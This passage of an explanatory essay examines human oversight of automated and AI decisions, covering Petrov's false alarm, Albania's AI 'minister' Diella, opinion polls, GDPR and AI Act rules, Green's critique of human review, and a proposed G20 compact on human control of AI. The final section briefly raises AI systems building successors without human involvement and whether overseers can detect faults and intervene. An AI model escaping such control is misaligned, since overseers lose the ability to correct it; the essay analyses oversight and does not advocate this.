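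Petrov also had some freedom to act on his judgement. A system that passed warnings straight to a launcher would have left no room for that judgement. But he could not have started a war alone, and nobody knows what the Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported the attack as real. They might well have waited for radar confirmation. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log.

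A few weeks earlier, on 1 September, Soviet officers mistook a Korean airliner that had strayed over their territory for a spy plane. A pilot shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. The officers were also professionals using their judgement at night with poor information, and their mistake did not come from a computer.

#### Mechanisms and rates

Petrov is famous because he correctly dismissed a warning when the stakes were enormous. An officer who dismissed every warning would have made the same decision that night, but would have been useless in a real attack. Petrov's one success therefore doesn't show whether officers like him improve a warning system. To find out, somebody would have to count the false alarms they passed on and the real threats they dismissed.

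Inquiries have a similar bias in the other direction, because governments usually hold them after disasters. No inquiry follows when a benefits officer telephones an employer and cancels a false debt, or when the operator on a test drive brakes in time. Someone who reads only these reports will find that supervision failed in nearly every case, however well it usually works.

Even the cause of a single crash can be hard to establish from a case history. Vasquez looked away from the road for about a third of her drive. If all test operators did the same, about a third of crashes would happen while the operator was looking away, even if looking away had no effect on the risk. The timing of events makes it fairly clear that looking away made a difference in her case. But estimating how much distraction raises the risk also requires knowing how often operators look away without crashing.

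MiDAS is a partial exception because the agency reviewed its fraud findings and could report what share it had reversed. That share comes from one program in one state, at a time when the program was badly designed, so applying it to any other fraud detector would be a mistake.

Cases are better at disproving general claims. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes refute the idea that pilots with an off switch can always deal with a faulty machine, and Petrov's decision refutes the idea that a person can never do better than a machine. Cases also give engineers specific assumptions to test. Boeing could have checked its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds before any crash, using a simulator and some ordinary airline pilots who hadn't been told what was coming.

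### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a seat in government to Diella, an AI system with the face of an actor in traditional dress. He assigned it to oversee all public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

The promise had some logic, because Albania wants to join the European Union by 2030 and has to reduce corruption to get in. Rama calls Albania a country of cousins, where officials find it hard to be impartial. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes a January 2026 interview in which he said that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and isn't afraid of reprisals. Plato wanted rulers to own no property for much the same reason.

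Diella's actual work has been more modest. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helps people find the right form and obtain official documents. That may have reduced petty corruption, since a citizen who gets a certificate online doesn't have to bribe a clerk for it. According to a January 2026 *New York Times* article reprinted by Alfapress, Diella would soon be able to summarise bids for tenders and assess which bidder was best qualified.

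Eight months later, it was still unclear whether this had happened. In *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, Pérez (2026) reports that journalists from the Balkan investigative network BIRN couldn't establish what role Diella played in tenders, and that the head of the procurement agency said it was still in development. In ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), one expert describes Diella as a standard electronic service with a face.

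In November 2026 the government presented a new system of centralised procurement. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, while Diella manages a virtual file for each business so that firms no longer have to collect paperwork for every bid. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that in a launch video the avatar cited more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents on e-Albania, and called procurement a newly assigned task. Rama also announced a second assistant, called Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. There is still no sign that Diella has awarded a contract.

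People controlled Diella throughout. The Albanian Government's list of ministers gives Rama responsibility for setting it up and running it. It is less clear whether that makes him legally answerable for anything Diella might decide. Pérez reports that no named person carries that legal responsibility, and the opposition took the question to the Constitutional Court. A human minister who signed a corrupt contract could go to prison, but prosecutors can do little against an avatar.

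The agency that built Diella is under investigation for corruption. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that in December 2025 prosecutors took action against eight people, including the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors suspect senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. By August 2026 authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but prosecutors had not yet indicted anybody. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

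The actor, Anila Bisha, has sued as well. She says she agreed to lend her face and voice to a website assistant, not to a minister, and wants €1 million in damages, according to DW. The government denies misusing her likeness. A court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let Bisha's case go ahead.

The allegations against the agency weaken the claim that software can't be corrupt, though they don't show that Diella is. Suppose an official who wants a friend's firm to win a road contract writes into the tender that bidders must own a type of machine only that firm has. A program that applied the criteria correctly would give the friend's firm the contract. An official who can no longer bribe the person marking the bids can still bribe the people who write the criteria, supply the data or maintain the program. Those people may be fewer and less visible than the members of the old committees.

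Albania has given a ministerial title to a machine that does operating tasks, so it hasn't yet tested whether a machine can govern. Even if Diella starts to rank bids, choosing the best offer under published criteria will remain mostly an operating task, because somebody else will still have decided that the country should buy a road rather than a clinic.

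## What the public says and what the law requires

Albanians never voted on whether to have an AI minister, but pollsters have asked people in other countries about replacing some legislators with AI. In January 2021, researchers surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, the United States and China for IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021*. They asked how people would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and giving those seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Of the European respondents, 51% were in favour.

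Support was highest in Spain (66%) and Italy (59%), while most people in Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK opposed the idea. About 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported it, but most of those over 55 didn't. In China 75% were in favour, and in the US 60% were against.

If the countries had equal samples, each had about 250 people, so a national figure could easily be off by six points. The European figure is too close to half to establish a majority, and only 16% were strongly in favour.

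The question also makes it easy to say yes. Many people would like fewer politicians, whatever replaced them. Its wording includes a guarantee that the algorithm would serve the respondent's interests, which a sceptic would doubt, and few people would turn down a human member of parliament with the same guarantee. The university then described the result as support for "replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms", though the question was about only some of the seats.

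Two years earlier, the university had found much lower support. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports that a quarter of people preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country. The sample was similar, about 2,500 adults according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). Support may have grown in two years, but the change of question could easily explain the whole difference.

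### Distrust of politicians

The university's researchers thought people were partly expressing a low opinion of politicians. TechCentral quotes Diego Rubio, who ran the centre behind the 2019 poll, as linking its result to growing mistrust of governments. In Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021), his colleague Oscar Jonsson explains the later poll's result in a similar way.

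Other answers in the 2021 survey support them.

| What Europeans would give to a machine, January 2021 | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Some seats in parliament | 51% |
| The decision on their visa to work abroad | about 33% |
| The decision on their welfare payments | about 30% |
| The decision on their mortgage | 25% |
| Driving their taxi home | 15% |

In one survey, 66% of Spaniards would give AI seats in parliament, but only 41% would let it decide their welfare payments, even though the survey introduced the payments question with a statement that AI is often more accurate than humans. Someone who thought AI was simply better than people at public decisions should support both. The comparison isn't perfect, because people had to choose between AI and a human for payments but not for parliament. They may also care more about next month's rent than about a few parliamentary seats. A better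 poll would offer half the sample an algorithm and the other half a panel of randomly chosen citizens. If the panel proved just as popular, that would suggest the answers reflect people's views of politicians more than their views of AI.

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 US adults how big a role AI should play in various activities (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). Unlike the earlier survey, this one didn't mention politicians. About 60% wanted AI to play no role in decisions about how to govern the country, while about 70% accepted at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefits claims. Americans therefore seem to distinguish roughly between governing decisions and operating tasks. Given Michigan's experience with MiDAS, they might also want to know what happens after AI flags a claim.

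### The same decision by a person or a machine

Experiments can separate what people think of a decision from what they think of whoever made it. Researchers describe the same decision to every participant, but tell some that a person made it and others that a machine did.

In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee compared how people judged the same management decisions when made by an algorithm or by a manager. When the decision seemed mechanical, such as scheduling shifts, participants rated the algorithm and the manager equally fair and trustworthy. When it seemed to need human judgement, such as evaluating someone's work, they rated the algorithm less fair.

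Theo Araujo and colleagues found more favorable attitudes toward AI in *In AI we trust?* (2020). Their 958 Dutch participants often rated decisions in health, justice and the media at least as highly when AI made them as when a human expert did. People's attitudes evidently depend a good deal on the example they are given.

In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich told 572 people that politicians, an AI system or both together would make a decision for the EU. Participants considered the AI system alone the least legitimate. They rated politicians with AI as highly as politicians alone for the process and the results, but thought politicians alone gave citizens more of a say.

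How people are treated also matters. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Minhao Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that Americans thought human judges were fairer than AI judges, but that a hearing and an understandable decision made up much of the difference. An AI judge that offered both seemed about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. A benefits office that replaces rushed officers with a program could therefore lose a lot of public trust unless it spends some of the savings on listening to people.

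All these participants judged invented cases in which they had nothing at stake. They also rated how fair a decision seemed, which is easy to confuse with how fair it was. An office could raise its fairness ratings by holding pleasant hearings that never changed a ruling.

### Willingness to ride in driverless cars

People are still wary of driverless cars, despite Waymo's good record. AAA, the US motoring organisation, reported in early 2025 that 13% of American drivers would trust a self-driving car to carry them, up from 9% a year earlier. About six in ten were afraid to ride in one.

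Most of these drivers lived in places without robotaxis. In San Francisco, where people see them every day, the campaign group GrowSF found that 67% of voters supported them in July 2025, up from 44% in 2023. GrowSF favours robotaxis, and San Franciscans aren't typical Americans, but the group polled the same city both times. Support rose despite the Cruise crash of October 2023.

Familiarity can mislead people, since drivers also get used to partial automation and then stop watching the road. A city can use the surveys to estimate how many residents might object or refuse to ride, but not to judge whether the cars are safe.

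### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known legal limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, people generally have safeguards, such as the right to contest the decision and to ask for a human to intervene.

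Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an agency may be tempted to add a person who does very little. If an officer signs 300 refusals a day without reading them, her agency can argue that a human made every decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, an agency can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign whatever the program recommends.

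The European Commission has proposed rewriting the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that national governments appeared to have dropped this change from an early compromise text. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can't start until the European Parliament also has a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the existing article still applies.

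### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has more detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include some systems that control access to essential services. The same source gives public benefits as an example of where people may struggle to tell whether AI has treated them unfairly.

Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse any result, and stop the system safely. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so an officer who supervises the system and can step in may be enough.

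Article 14 also requires companies to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. That is a modest aim, given that some drivers on Volvo's test track hit the obstacle despite clear warnings about the car's limits. The article covers what overseers must be able to do, and a company could comply without measuring how many errors they catch.

A stronger rule applies to systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. If each of them wrongly accepts 40% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 16%. Separate confirmation matters because the figure stays at 40% if the second person simply trusts the first. But where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, they can exempt police and border officials, whose mistakes can get someone detained.

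None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed the rules in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. For public authorities this exemption is temporary, and the original Act gave their older systems until August 2030 to comply. Somebody refused a benefit next year may therefore have to rely on Article 22.

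### British and American rules for agencies

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but loosened its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine alone, on nearly any usual legal ground for using personal data. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond, give them access to a human and allow them to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so an agency couldn't simply automate its decision on the claim from the man with a bad back.

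The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder to defend a decision that someone signed without reading. But for ordinary data, British law now relies mainly on people complaining after an automated decision has been made.

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people, such as those about loans or public housing. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people harmed by the system should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system.

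Testing before use is better than adding a signature afterwards. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive the requirements, and a later administration can replace the memorandum without asking Congress. The memorandum also doesn't bind state agencies, such as the one that ran MiDAS.

### A careful driver or a person on board

Lawmakers can require a self-driving car to drive well or require a person to be in it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the first approach. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer than they would be without these cars.

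That is a higher standard than matching the average driver, and it is harder to test. British officials will have to decide how much better than average counts as careful, which they can't determine from crash data.

When a car is driving itself under the Act's new system, the person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives. Responsibility shifts to the company behind the car, which would therefore find it much harder to use that person as a moral crumple zone.

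Some American politicians want to require a person in self-driving vehicles. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have put a trained human operator in every heavy self-driving truck, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed a similar rule for self-driving cars.

Such a rule is easy to enforce, because a police officer can look through the window, but whether it would prevent crashes is less clear. The operator in Uber's test car was looking down before it crashed. An operator might help more while a company is new to a city, or with jobs such as securing a truck's load. The Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, supported the California bills partly to protect jobs. That is a legitimate aim, but a legislature should weigh it openly, because a rule that saves drivers' jobs may cause other people's deaths if the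 cars are safer without drivers.

### What 41 policies assume

Green examined whether rules like these can work. He reviewed 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in US courts and child protection. He sorted them by the role they give people.

| What the policy relies on | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | A token human role gets round it |
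| Human discretion over the program's advice | 14 | People usually override programs badly |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Nobody defines it, and its usual ingredients rarely help |

Under policies that call for meaningful input, overseers are generally supposed to be able to disagree with the program, understand it and weigh all other relevant factors. Judges' overrides of risk scores suggest that the power to disagree isn't enough. Explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

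Some guidance also treats a program as the real decision-maker if officials agree with it too often. This could encourage officials to override the program's good rulings to prove that they are in charge. Green argues that the remedy for a program that needs constant correction is to fix it or stop using it.

Green's second criticism is that these policies make faulty systems look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it needs a better defence than the judge's freedom to ignore it.

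In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a face match that was plainly wrong. The companies that supplied the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Its matches may still be worth following up, like anonymous tips, but the chief and the suppliers had chosen to give officers such an unreliable tool.

The child-protection trials suggest that Green is too pessimistic about what people can do, but his complaint that governments hardly ever check this is much harder to rebut. In 2022 he found no policy that required agencies to test people and the program together before using them.

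### Institutional oversight in two stages

Green would make agencies do that testing. In the first stage, an agency would have to explain in writing why it should use the program. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by police, however accurate the program was. For other uses, whether an agency could use the program would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs.

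| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy program | People decide, with the program's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy program | The program decides, mostly or entirely alone | People decide, with the program's help only if research shows a benefit |

A program that adds up payslips accurately belongs in the bottom left, where too much human involvement could make decisions worse. But a ruling on how much pain makes someone unable to work belongs on the right, however good the program is.

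If people are to work with the program, the agency must show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests starting with members of the public in a laboratory, because such tests are quick and harmless, and then testing the officials who will do the job. The agency would keep monitoring the officials afterwards.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the program starts. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. National agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them, as US agencies already do with new regulations.

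This would probably have made Robodebt harder to launch, because officials would have had to publish a legal basis they didn't have. It wouldn't stop a determined government from publishing a bad argument and approving the program anyway. The process also takes time, and Green puts the burden of proof on the program rather than on the officers it would replace. An office whose staff get 3% of claims wrong could continue for years without having to justify itself, while a program that gets 1% wrong would have to wait for a hearing. A fairer version would make the agency publish both error rates.

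### Someone to appeal to

A supporter of human review can accept much of Green's evidence and still want a person at the end of the process. A claimant who thinks the program is wrong needs someone who will listen, can change the ruling and must answer for the result.

Green doubts that this right is worth much. People have to ask for a review after the harm has begun, many don't know how to, and the reviewer may be bad at judging the program's decisions. But if people who were wrongly refused are more likely to appeal, a reviewer who hears only appeals sees a larger share of errors than one who checks every file. Suppose a program refuses 4,000 claims, 120 of them wrongly, and half of the people it wrongly refused appeal, as do 5% of the others. The reviewer gets 254 appeals, and 60 of them, almost a quarter, should succeed. If she corrects 30% of the errors and wrongly reverses 1% of the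 correct refusals, as in the earlier examples, she fixes 18 errors and makes about two new ones. If she had read all 4,000 refusals, she would have fixed 36 errors and made about 39 new ones.

She would probably do better than that, because claimants can give her information the program didn't have. But she can't help the 60 people whom the program wrongly refused and who never appealed. They need the office to check a random sample of refusals and to send letters that explain in plain words how to appeal. So the reply supports a right to human review, but it doesn't show that a reviewer makes a bad program safe.

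### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He was more worried about AI systems that build their successors with little or no human involvement than about benefits offices. Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

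*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails. AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check the developers' work. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

Burnham told MPs that there has to be "control at every level" and called his principles the start of a conversation (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). "What we want" could refer to users, companies, voters or governments, which often want different things. It is also unclear whether people would have to be in, on or over the loop. A government that let AI write its benefits rules could claim to meet the first guardrail if ministers were able to switch the AI off.

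Burnham also said that elected governments should shape AI's future, but the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose national leaders are not chosen in free elections. An agreement those countries could sign might keep humans in control without giving most people a say.

The proposal doesn't yet specify whether the Compact would be binding, who would inspect companies or what would happen to one that refused. *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes almost a decade of cooperative G20 statements on AI, but the principles its members adopted in 2019 were non-binding. The US may not want anything stronger. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026).

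Even willing governments might not know how to keep the promise. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The institute had no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. It is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Those standards will need to specify how an inspector could test whether people can still notice a fault and step in. Otherwise, a company could satisfy the Compact by providing a stop button, even if nobody could tell when to use it.
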